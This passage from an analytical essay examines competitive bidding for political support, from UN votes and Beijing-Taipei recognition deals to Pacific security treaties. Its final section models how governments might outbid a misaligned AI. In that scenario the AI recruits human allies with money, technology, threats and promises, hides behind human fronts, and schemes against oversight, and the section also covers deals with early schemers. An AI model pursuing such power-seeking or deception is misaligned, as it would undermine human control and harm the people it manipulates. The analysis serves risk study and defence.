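None of this shows that anyone was bidding against the United States. A permanent member that opposes a resolution can veto it, so it has little reason to pay for votes. A bidding contest is more likely when the opponent would rather not use its veto. In early 2003 the United States wanted the council to authorise the invasion of Iraq and reportedly promised rich rewards to rotating members. France had threatened a veto, but its foreign minister still toured Angola, Cameroon and Guinea to ask for their support. The United States never got the nine votes it needed and dropped the resolution.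 Members may have had other reasons to refuse, but refusing is risky. Yemen lost US aid after it voted against the use of force before the first Gulf War.

### Rival donors during and after the Cold War

During the Cold War, a leader who disliked one superpower's conditions could turn to the other. Thad Dunning argued in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) that this made Western threats to cut off aid to undemocratic African governments hard to believe, because a donor that followed through might lose a client to the Soviet Union. In data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997, he found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy only from 1987, as Soviet competition faded.

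The result fits the idea that rivalry lets leaders keep aid without giving up power. But many other pressures for democracy grew at the same time, so the timing alone can't prove it. Bermeo (2016), in *Aid is Not Oil*, studied a wider group of countries and found that aid made democratic change less likely during the Cold War but generally not afterwards, except in countries of particular strategic importance to donors.

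China has since become a rival donor, and researchers disagree about how the United States responds. *Contesting Influence* (Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro 2026) estimates that a 1% increase in Chinese aid to a country brings a 0.33% increase in US aid. If China gave $300 million and the United States $100 million, another $30 million from China would bring about $3.3 million from the United States. *Racing for Influence* finds instead that the two donors tend to avoid each other's recipients and compete mainly in democracies, especially after a change of government, when each can try to win over new leaders. These findings may not describe US policy since 2025, when the government closed its main aid agency.

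The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2020) describes a study that found that increases in aid often made relations between donor and recipient worse, particularly in countries where both China and the United States were donors. A donor may be using aid to press for changes the recipient dislikes, or giving more because it is already losing influence.

### Beijing and Taipei

The longest-running contest of this kind is between the governments in Beijing and Taipei, each of which has sought recognition as the government of China. Beijing refuses diplomatic relations with any state that recognises Taiwan, so each state has to choose between them.

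| Date | Event | States recognising Taiwan, including the Vatican |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Both sides compete for recognition | About 30 |
| May 2008 | Informal truce begins | 23 |
| May 2016 | Truce breaks down | 22 |
| June 2017 | Panama switches | 20 |
| September 2019 | Solomon Islands and Kiribati switch | 15 |
| December 2021 | Nicaragua switches | 14 |
| March 2023 | Honduras switches | 13 |
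| January 2024 | Nauru switches | 12 |
| October 2026 | No further change | 12 |

The counts for 2017 and 2019 come from ChinaFile's *The World Is Deserting Taiwan. How Should the U.S. Respond?* (2017) and *Taiwan Is Losing Allies. What Should Taipei (and D.C.) Do?* (2019), and the latest count comes from Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026).

When Beijing and Taipei were both willing to pay for diplomatic recognition, a small state could sell it more than once. Nauru, with about 10,000 people, switched to Beijing in 2002 for a reported package of more than $130 million, over $10,000 per inhabitant. It returned to Taipei in 2005 and went back to Beijing in 2024. St Lucia switched to Beijing in 1997 and returned to Taipei in 2007.

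Ordinary citizens may have seen little of this money. A leaked US diplomatic cable described monthly payments from Taiwan to Nauru's ministers and other members of parliament, with little accounting for how they spent the money. Secret offers could also fail. In 2006 Taiwan entrusted about $30 million to two middlemen to win recognition from Papua New Guinea, but it didn't get the recognition and the money disappeared. Taiwan's foreign minister and vice-premier resigned over the affair in 2008.

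Later that month a new president, Ma Ying-jeou, took office in Taipei and proposed a truce. For the next eight years the two sides mostly stopped taking each other's diplomatic partners, in effect colluding as buyers. This weakened the position of sellers such as Gambia, which broke with Taiwan in November 2013 but had to wait until March 2016 for Beijing to establish relations. By then Taiwan had elected a president, Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing distrusted. Ten states broke relations with Taiwan during her time in office.

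By then China had far more resources than Taiwan. Its economy was little more than twice the size of Taiwan's in 1990 but more than 20 times the size in 2023. Tsai's government repeatedly said that it would not compete with Beijing in "dollar diplomacy". The weaker buyer in Dekel and colleagues' model likewise declines to compete, but Tsai's government may also have been responding to the 2008 scandal, which had made large payments unpopular in Taiwan.

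### What the recent switchers asked for

Taiwan's existing aid set a minimum that Beijing had to beat, even without counter-offers. Reuters reported that the Solomon Islands government spent months reviewing its options in 2019 while Beijing offered $8.5 million in development funds to replace Taiwan's support. Taiwan had long paid for funds that members of parliament spent in their constituencies. After the switch, China financed a similar fund, and Australia's ABC reported that 39 of the 50 members received payments from it in 2021. Much of the benefit therefore went to the people whose support the prime minister needed, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model predicts.

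Kiribati switched from Taiwan to China four days after the Solomon Islands did. Taiwan's foreign minister, Joseph Wu, said that Kiribati had asked for a large grant to buy passenger aircraft, and that Taiwan had offered a loan instead. He said Beijing had promised to pay for several aircraft and ferries. PINA's *Diplomatic switch from Taiwan to China ‘a positive outcome’* (2024) reports that some new members of Kiribati's parliament approved of the change, though they are not neutral judges of it.

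The bargaining is clearest in the case of Honduras, because both sides described it in public. Its foreign minister, Eduardo Reina, said that Honduras had asked Taiwan to double its yearly aid to $100 million and renegotiate $600 million of debt. Taiwan's foreign minister, Joseph Wu, said that Honduras had asked for $2.45 billion, including $90 million for a hospital, $350 million for a dam and $2 billion to pay off debt. Reina replied that most of the $2.45 billion was a proposal to refinance debt, not a request for a gift. Refinancing might have cost Taiwan only a fraction of the $2 billion.

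In January 2024, two days after Taiwan elected its vice-president, Lai Ching-te, as president, Nauru announced that it was again switching diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China. Taiwan's foreign ministry said that Nauru had been comparing the two sides' offers. According to Taiwanese press reports, Nauru had asked Taiwan for A$125 million to cover money it expected to lose from a migrant-processing centre that Australia paid for.

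Most of these figures come from Taiwan, which had reason to say that the allies it lost had asked for too much. Some reported offers are also hard to believe. Burkina Faso's foreign minister said in 2017 that his country had turned down offers of $50 billion or more, several times its annual output, to recognise Beijing. The country switched recognition to Beijing the following year.

Taiwanese officials disagree about whether Taiwan was outbid in Nicaragua or gave up. Lee (2026), in *Dead ambassador to Nicaragua's book makes waves*, reports that a former ambassador's posthumous book says Taiwan voluntarily gave up relations with Nicaragua in 2021. The foreign ministry replied that it had worked to save relations until the last minute.

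### Why twelve states remain

If recognition simply went to the richer buyer, Beijing should have been able to win over most of the states that still recognize Taiwan by now. It may prefer to hold off so that it can threaten to take them, and do so when it wants to punish Taiwan. The timing of Nauru's switch fits this explanation, but Nauru also had a budget problem.

Some states have also found reasons to stay with Taiwan. St Vincent and the Grenadines' prime minister, Godwin Friday, leads a party that once promised to recognise Beijing. But the Jamaica Gleaner's *St Vincent mark 45 years of diplomatic ties with Asian island* (2026) reports that he visited Taipei in August 2026 and promised closer cooperation. The remaining allies can offer Taiwan support that is now scarce. Focus Taiwan's *Paraguay, Eswatini, Palau advocate for Taiwan's inclusion in UN* (2026) reports that the three countries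 called for Taiwan's inclusion in the United Nations that September.

Few states still recognize Taiwan, which gives those that do some bargaining power, but only if Taiwan is willing to pay. In 2022 Paraguay's president publicly asked for $1 billion of Taiwanese investment, while his country's farmers wanted better access to the Chinese market. Paraguay's next president kept relations with Taiwan, so the request may have been more a bargaining position than a firm condition.

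Beijing can also punish a state for refusing. In 2017 it stopped group tours to Palau, where about half of all tourists were Chinese. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) models rival powers that use both payments and economic threats. Using Cold War data, it finds that these tools bring countries closer to the power using them but are expensive. A threat raises the amount a rival must offer but gives the courted state nothing.

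### Honduras considers going back

The contest between China and Taiwan for Honduras's recognition reopened after Nasry Asfura, who had promised to restore relations with Taiwan, became president in January 2026. Honduran shrimp farmers had a strong reason to support him because they had lost tariff-free access to Taiwan after Honduras switched recognition to China in 2023.

In June a Taiwanese official said that Taiwan and Honduras were discussing a return to diplomatic relations (Lagos, *Taiwán revela conversaciones con Honduras para restablecer relaciones diplomáticas*, 2026). Honduras's foreign ministry flatly denied this (Laínez, *Cancillería de Honduras desmiente rotundamente acercamientos oficiales para restablecer relaciones diplomáticas*, 2026). China's embassy then publicly backed the denial (La Prensa, *Embajada de China respalda a Honduras por descartar vínculos con Taiwán*, 2026).

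But the government didn't rule out a change. Quintero (2026), in *Honduras definirá su relación con China o Taiwán bajo el interés nacional*, quotes the foreign minister, Mireya Agüero, as saying that commercial, economic and political interests, not campaign promises, would decide the matter. Proceso Digital's *Desafío* (2026) reported a few days later that the government was still considering both options.

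Taiwan has become more welcoming, at least in public. In 2022 Wu said Taiwan would not actively try to win back its former Pacific allies, according to PINA's *Taiwan will not actively try and persuade former allies in the Pacific* (2022). Focus Taiwan's *Honduran lawmaker visits Taiwan, meets with FM amid severed ties* (2026) reports that in September 2026 his successor met a visiting Honduran congressman and said Taiwan was open to all possibilities. By mid-November Honduras still had not switched back, and another member of its congress was questioning what the country had gained from China and asking to resume trade relations with Taiwan, according to La Prensa's *Rashid Mejía pide retomar relaciones comerciales con Taiwán* (2026).

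Honduras may be using the possibility of restoring ties with Taiwan to get more from Beijing. This could work even if Taiwan never makes an offer, as long as Beijing thinks it might. But a government that keeps switching sides makes its promises less valuable, because a buyer will pay less for support it expects to lose at the next election.

### Treaties that restrict later offers

A buyer can pay a state to give up its freedom to accept certain later offers from rivals. The United States has long done this through its Compacts of Free Association with Palau, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia. It provides money and defence, and can keep other countries' armed forces out. In 2024 it approved $7.1 billion for the three countries over 20 years.

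Australia began seeking similar powers after the Solomon Islands signed a security agreement with China in April 2022. Its Falepili Union treaty with Tuvalu took effect in August 2024. Australia promised to help Tuvalu after a natural disaster or military attack and to admit up to 280 Tuvaluans a year as permanent residents. In return, Tuvalu agreed to get Australia's consent before making security arrangements with anyone else, including on policing, ports and telecommunications. More than four-fifths of Tuvalu's population registered for the first visa ballot, which suggests that Australia's offer would be very hard for a rival to match.

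Nauru signed its own treaty with Australia in December 2024. Australia promised A$100 million for Nauru's budget and A$40 million for policing and security over five years. In return, it gained a say over Nauru's security, banking and telecommunications arrangements with others. Within a year, Nauru had sold Beijing diplomatic recognition and Australia a limit on its security ties with others. The Solomon Islands also benefited from having a second kind of support to sell. Taiwan was no longer bidding for its recognition, but Australia was competing with China over security. In December 2024, Australia promised A$190 million for the Solomon Islands police.

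A state should ask for enough in a treaty to make up for the offers it will then have to refuse. Suppose Australia would pay 10 a year if it had no rival and 30 if China also bid, and China is equally likely to bid or stay out. If the state thinks Australia would win either way, it can expect an average of 20 a year without a treaty, so it should want at least that much to sign one. If it wrongly thinks China has only a one-in-ten chance of bidding, it might accept 12. Australia might be willing to pay more than 20, because without a treaty it could lose the contest.

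These treaties limit competition without ending it. Tuvalu can leave the Falepili Union with 12 months' notice, so a rival could still win it over by offering enough to replace everything Australia provides. Papua New Guinea's defence treaty with Australia, signed in October 2025, bars either country from agreements that would prevent it from carrying out the treaty, but doesn't require Australia's approval for each new agreement. In September 2025 Vanuatu postponed signing a package worth A$500 million because some ministers feared it would restrict infrastructure funding from other countries.

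## Scenarios in which governments and firms bid against a resource-rich AI

Some researchers think a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might pay humans to become its allies. It could court a government, a company's directors or an alliance of states. Governments and firms that want to keep the AI under control would bid against it for their support.

### Who expects an AI to recruit people

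In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman describes an AI that escapes its developers' control and approaches countries that are behind in AI. It asks for infrastructure for running servers or building robots, and offers technology that would help them catch up. A government might distrust the offer but would know that another country might accept it. Shulman compares this with the conquest of Mexico, where the Spanish overthrew the Aztecs with mostly local forces and gradually subjugated those allies too.

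In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could recruit people with threats, valuable inventions, or promises to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. He also summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a superintelligent AI could quickly create vast wealth for itself or any human allies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that an AI could seek bargaining leverage by breaking into critical systems, but it cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AIs pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

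An AI might not need allies. Shulman says that if governments built automated armies without noticing that an AI controlled them, the AI could stop obeying orders. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, quotes Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's view that the most capable AIs "may simply not need anything from humans". Bidding therefore matters most while an AI has something to offer but still depends on people for chips, electricity, territory or legal cover.

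*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that Karnofsky's account leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of the real world. Those omissions include counter-offers from governments. None of these works models a contest in which an AI and governments bid for the same group, so applying the vote-buying models to such a contest is an inference, and the resulting sums are illustrations rather than forecasts.

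### Three possible purses

Shulman thinks an AI could steal money online, but adds that tens of billions of dollars would not build a nation-scale military. A sum of $20 billion is less than 0.3% of the roughly $7 trillion the US federal government spends in a year, but it is far more than buyers of political support have paid. Nauru switched recognition to Beijing in 2002 for a reported $130 million, and the rival AI campaign groups spent about $72 million for or against candidates in the 2026 midterms. An AI with $20 billion could therefore buy a great deal of support if nobody bid against it, but a large government could easily outspend it.

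An AI that secretly directed a large company might control more. A few of the largest companies take in over $500 billion a year, though most of that goes on staff, suppliers and equipment. For comparison, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) cites data showing that private investment in AI worldwide reached about $150 billion in 2024. Assuming that an AI could spend $200 billion through a single company therefore seems generous. It could spend the money only until directors, auditors or banks noticed, although it could disguise some payments as ordinary contracts or jobs.

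The third source of money for the AI is an automated economy. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If 300 million copies each made a profit of $10,000, they would earn $3 trillion. He thinks the AIs could eventually have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one, which produces more than $110 trillion a year.

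That is an estimate of what AIs might produce, which is probably much more than they could spend on allies. The copies would have to act together, and at first the companies running them would own the income. Adding so many workers would also lower the price of whatever they sold.

### Protecting a coalition of nine

Suppose nine governments agree to deny an AI the computing power it wants, and the agreement works as long as enough of them keep to it. The defenders are the governments and firms trying to hold this coalition together. The nine members are indifferent between the AI and the defenders. The table uses the hurdle factor, which is the number of members divided by the smallest number of them the second buyer must win over.

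| Members the coalition needs | Members the AI must win over | Defenders pay first: multiple of the AI's purse | Cost against $20 billion | Cost against $200 billion | AI pays first: multiple of the defenders' purse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 | $180 billion | $1.8 trillion | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.25 | $45 billion | $450 billion | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.8 | $36 billion | $360 billion | 1.8 |

Shulman's scenario is closest to the first row if one host country can give the AI everything it needs. The defenders then have to offer each member as much as the AI's entire budget. If the AI needs help from five countries, the defenders can protect the coalition for a fifth as much. Ensuring that no single country or company can supply everything an AI wants could therefore save the defenders far more than bargaining over the price of each member's loyalty.

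The United States alone could afford any of the sums in the $20 billion column. Protecting all nine members against $200 billion would take about a quarter of annual US federal spending, which is possible in an emergency but hard to imagine as a precaution. Even the factor of 1.8 would be out of reach against an AI with an income as large as the human economy's.

The order of offers decides the result over a wide range of budgets. When the coalition needs all nine members, the last buyer to bid wins if the defenders have between one and nine times the AI's money. When it needs five, the range is about 0.56 to 1.8 times.

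The AI could probably often make the last offer. Governments make many of their offers through aid programmes and treaties, which an AI could study before approaching a member in secret. Governments may also need a legislature's approval to raise an offer. But a member that wanted more money would have a reason to reveal the AI's offer, as small states have played Beijing and Taipei off against each other.

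Members would probably care which side they took. Suppose each values the alliance or fears what the AI might do later, and so would want an extra $2 billion to side with the AI.

| Members the coalition needs | Defenders' cost if they pay first against $20 billion: indifferent / loyal members | AI's cost if it pays first against $20 billion: indifferent / loyal members |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | $180 billion / $162 billion | $20 billion / $22 billion |
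| 6 | $45 billion / $27 billion | $30 billion / $48 billion |
| 5 | $36 billion / $18 billion | $36 billion / $54 billion |

This loyalty cuts the defenders' cost by half when the coalition needs five members, but by only a tenth when it needs all nine. If both sides could keep raising their offers for a majority, a dollar of preference would be worth about 50 cents of budget. Defenders with just over $11 billion could then hold the coalition against an AI with $20 billion.

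Loyalty would also vary between members. If eight of the nine would never deal with the AI and the ninth was indifferent, the defenders would have to pay only the ninth, at a cost of $20 billion. But they would need to know which member was indifferent.

### Offers that cost an AI little

An AI's best offer would probably be intellectual property rather than money. Shulman suggests that the intellectual property embodied in an advanced AI might be worth as much as the planet. A design for a medicine or a more efficient power plant costs almost nothing to copy, so the AI could offer it to all nine members without having to divide its money among them.

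A bribe that defectors don't have to split would undo most of the advantage of a large coalition. Suppose the AI offers a technology worth $20 billion to each country that defects. If the coalition needs five members, the defenders must pay five countries $20 billion each, or $100 billion in total. If the AI offered $20 billion in cash instead, it would have to split the money, and the defenders would need only $36 billion.

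Some technology, such as military technology, is worth much less to a country whose neighbour also gets it, so the AI could not promise the same advantage to all nine. The defenders may also have advanced AI and could share its benefits just as easily. In Shulman's scenario, the countries most open to a deal are those the leading powers have shut out, which suggests that sharing technology early could leave an AI with less to offer.

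An AI could also run many negotiations at once. If it needed to break only one of ten separate nine-member coalitions, each needing five members, the defenders would have to protect all ten against its full budget. The hurdle factors would add up to 18, as they do when a bill must pass several chambers, so the defenders would have to spend $360 billion to hold off an AI with $20 billion. More negotiations would also help the AI find members who would accept very little.

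Shulman expects an AI to negotiate better than the best human politicians, partly because it could know much more about the people it dealt with. But he doesn't think persuasion would be a "magic weapon", because people often resist it. The AI could add threats to its offers, as Montesinos did with the owner of Channel 2 in Peru. Paying a member more does not protect that member from threats, so the defenders might have to offer protection as well.

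Promises about the future could be the AI's cheapest offers. Karnofsky describes a promise of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. This is an outcome promise, which the AI would fulfill using what it gained by winning. An AI with little cash could therefore promise more than any government, provided that people believed it.

### Defenders who wait for one another

The calculations so far treat the defenders as one buyer, but several governments and companies would benefit from stopping the AI, and each would prefer that another paid.

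Suppose three governments would each lose $30 billion if the AI broke a coalition that needs six loyal members, and any of them could protect it for $27 billion. Compared with nobody paying, a government gains $3 billion if it pays and $30 billion if another government pays instead. If all three decide at the same time and follow the same strategy, each pays only about 5% of the time in equilibrium. There is then an 85% chance that nobody pays, although the three would lose $90 billion between them.

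Splitting the bill would leave each government $21 billion better off. In other equilibria, one government always pays, and a country with much more at stake than the others might accept that role. A government can solve the problem among its own companies by taxing them, but nobody can tax governments in the same way, so the problem is likely to be worse when the defenders are from different countries.

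The defenders might also not realise what they are bidding against. Karnofsky expects that people could see AIs gathering resources and behaving unethically without knowing how serious the threat was. A government that put the chance of a $30 billion loss at one in ten would spend no more than about $3 billion to prevent it.

### Taxing, freezing and outlawing the bidder

Governments can change the rules of the contest, an advantage that the vote-buying models leave out. In the all-pay auction, the politician excludes the richest bidder to collect more from the others. Governments would exclude an AI to stop it from winning, and they might not have to match its offers at all. Legal risk similarly counted against Novo Nordisk's bid for Metsera.

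Taxing the AI economy would give governments more to spend and leave the AI with less. Suppose that the human economy and an AI-run economy each produce $100 trillion, and that governments collect a third of the human economy's output. If they could not tax the AI economy, the AI would have three times their income. If they taxed it at the same rate, each side would have about $67 trillion. To be sure of keeping a coalition that needs five of its nine members, governments would have to tax the AI economy at about 52%, or at about 87% if the coalition needs all nine. These figures assume that governments could spend all their revenue on the contest, which they could not.

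Freezing the AI's assets works faster. If the defenders froze half of the AI's $20 billion, the cost of protecting a coalition that needs five members would fall from $36 billion to $18 billion. A penalty for dealing with the AI has the same effect as loyalty. If each member expected to lose $4 billion in trade by defecting, the defenders would not have to pay the coalition's members anything.

Members have to believe that the defenders would impose the penalty. In the simplest of Thompson's models, an AI chooses between buying a resource and stealing it, and people then decide whether to punish theft. They punish it only if doing so would hurt them less than tolerating it, and an AI that knows this will steal whenever punishment would hurt them more. Trade sanctions on a defecting country also hurt those who impose them, so a threat to sanction a large economy might not be credible.

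These powers are also much less useful against a buyer that governments cannot identify. Karnofsky points out that human allies could own property on an AI's behalf, which would make it hard for the authorities to detect the danger. Patel suggested to Shulman that an AI might pretend to be a human criminal group. People who would never knowingly help an AI might then sell it their support at the usual price. Requiring buyers to prove who they are could therefore help the defenders more than a larger budget would.

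### Whether members would believe the AI

An AI that expects to become much stronger has trouble making believable promises because, as Mohseni explains, its partners have no reason to expect it to honour an agreement after it has outgrown them. No court could make the AI pay, and the fate of the Spaniards' allies in Mexico gives potential partners good reason to doubt it. If a member thought the AI had a 40% chance of keeping its promise and a government had an 80% chance, the AI would have to offer at least twice as much as the government.

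The AI could avoid this problem by paying first. Shulman expects it to provide some immediate benefits that the other side could check. This would use up resources that a promise would not, and the member might take the payment and refuse to help. Distrust therefore gives an AI a reason to favour offers it can deliver now over promises about the future, even though the amount it could promise is almost unlimited.

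Technology again weakens this limit, because an AI can prove that a design works by giving it away. It could also offer a series of small exchanges, so that neither side risked much in any one of them. A government that accepted each exchange because it looked safe could still end up giving the AI enough infrastructure that it no longer needed the government.

### Paying AIs to take the human side

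The defenders could also use AI systems to find weak members, detect secret offers and make counter-offers. A comment on *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that if AIs with roughly human skills exist for several years first, far more capable systems will arrive in a world very different from today's. Karnofsky is less reassured by a balance of power among AIs, because it would not help if the AIs coordinated against people. A defender would be worse off with an AI that secretly worked for the other side than with no AI.

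Several researchers therefore propose paying AIs to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It could help either people or a more powerful AI that comes later. People have an advantage because they can negotiate openly now, while the later AI can't yet make an offer. In return for payment, the early AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security flaws.

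Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making it cheaper to pay AIs not to rebel by training them to value each extra dollar less than the last. If an AI valued resources in proportion to their amount and thought a rebellion had a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half of everything it could seize. In Forethought's main example, a risk-averse AI would accept about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay. A much less risk-averse AI would require about $3.94 million.

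Other buyers might then try to outbid the developers for the AI's loyalty. Forethought replies that a risk-averse AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. In the same example, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe.

But this also works against the developers. If the AI thought a rival was 60% likely to pay, the rival could win it over by offering less than $200, and the developers could not win it back with any offer while it thought they were only 51% likely to pay. Paying AIs could therefore lead to a contest over credibility, and the developers would have to keep their promises consistently to win it.

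Developers may struggle to make offers that an AI can trust. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what an AI sees, so the AI can't easily tell whether an offer is real. AIs also aren't legal persons and can't enforce contracts, so Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold the money and represent the AI's interests. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* warns that a company may be unable to guarantee promises about the distant future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon.

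These deals probably wouldn't work with the most dangerous AIs. Forethought's version works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and an AI almost certain of winning wouldn't think that. Training the AI to be risk-averse might also fail, because an AI that avoids small gambles may still take a large one. Forethought reports that in its first experiments, risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical high stakes.

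Thompson adds that if an AI doesn't want people's resources but harms them as a side effect, they might pay it to do less harm. This resembles the steelmakers paying the carmakers not to bid. It could be much cheaper than protecting every coalition the AI might approach, but people would need a way to ensure the AI kept the agreement.

### Several AIs

More than one AI might bid for human support. If two AIs with $20 billion each worked together, the cost of protecting a coalition that needs five members would double to $72 billion. If they wanted different things, they might bid against each other and raise the price of each member, but the members could still lose overall. In Iaryczower and Oliveros's three-member example, competition between two equally harmful buyers only halved the members' expected loss.

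Thompson is more optimistic about rivalry between superintelligent AIs, even if none of them cares about people. In one model, each AI controls an area and can take whatever people there produce, but people can move some of their production to another AI's area. Suppose an AI could either take 100 this year and only 20 a year after people moved production away, or take 60 every year and keep that production in its area. It would do better by taking 60 if it valued next year's income more than half as much as this year's. The option to move production therefore gives people some protection even if they have no power to punish the AI.

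The weak point is Thompson's assumption that the rival takes less from newcomers, for example because it needs less of what they produce. If the rivals collude or all want the same resources, people gain little by moving. Thompson argues that even a single AI with no rivals would refrain from taking everything if it was patient enough, because people who lost everything would produce less. It would behave like an autocrat who taxes the population, which is better than catastrophe but much worse than a fair trade.

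In his bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough for themselves, so that there is little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose a trade is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4. The AI will pay if it values a delayed benefit at 80% or more of an immediate one. A group whose political support is sought could likewise refuse to help until it was paid.

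All these results hold only if the AI wants something people produce. Thompson thinks it would, because even an AI better than people at everything might leave some work to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. Mohseni accepts that this gives people some bargaining power but doubts it would be enough. If an AI could produce 90% as much without people, their cooperation would be worth at most 10% of its output. Competition between AIs could not push the human share of resources above 10%, and people might need more than that to live as well as they did before AI.

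Rival bids are unlikely to protect people indefinitely. A higher bid from another AI helps people only while their support is worth buying, and that support would lose value as AIs learned to replace it.

Mohseni also shows that an AI's dependence on people does not help every group. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. The same competition would make it hard for people to hold back production, as Thompson suggests, unless they acted together. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, can charge much more. Montesinos's television owners had this kind of power, unlike his politicians. Other people may gain nothing from what such a group is paid.

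Competition could also favour the AIs with the most resources. In another of Mohseni's models, AIs that keep more resources spread faster, so those that leave a share to people become less common unless someone penalises the others. Suppose caring AIs leave 20% of their resources to people. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 15%. That is less than the caring AIs give up, so the selfish AIs spread. The monitors would have to take more than 40% to stop them.

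### Bidding for public opinion

An AI that could persuade voters cheaply might not need to pay their representatives. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how elites would use cheap AI persuasion when they need majority support for a policy. In the model, a single elite that might change its mind later tends to push opinion towards an even split, because it can then win a majority for either policy by persuading very few people.

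A rival changes this, because an evenly split public is just as easy for the rival to win over. In Kunievsky's model, two opposed elites take turns in power, and each may try to build a majority so large that the other won't pay to reverse it. A first mover in Groseclose and Snyder's model buys more votes than it needs for the same reason.

Suppose persuading a fifth of the public costs an elite exactly as much as winning is worth to it. A majority of at least 70% is safe, because the rival would have to persuade a fifth of the public or more to bring it down to 50%. If AI made persuasion cheap enough to move two-fifths of the public for the same cost, only a majority of at least 90% would be safe. If moving half the public cost less than winning was worth, no majority would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, opinion moves back towards an even split when persuasion is very cheap, because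 neither elite can deter the other.

In Kunievsky's model, both elites have the same persuasion technology. If an AI could instead move 40% of the public for what it costs a government to move 20%, the AI would need a 70% majority to keep the government from reversing it, while the government would need 90% to be safe from the AI. Better persuasion technology would help the government close this gap, but it would also make every majority easier to overturn. The model probably understates the government's difficulty, because it lets only the elite in power change opinion in a given period, and an AI could act without being in power. But it may also overstate the AI's advantage, since voters might trust a campaign less if they knew an AI was behind it.
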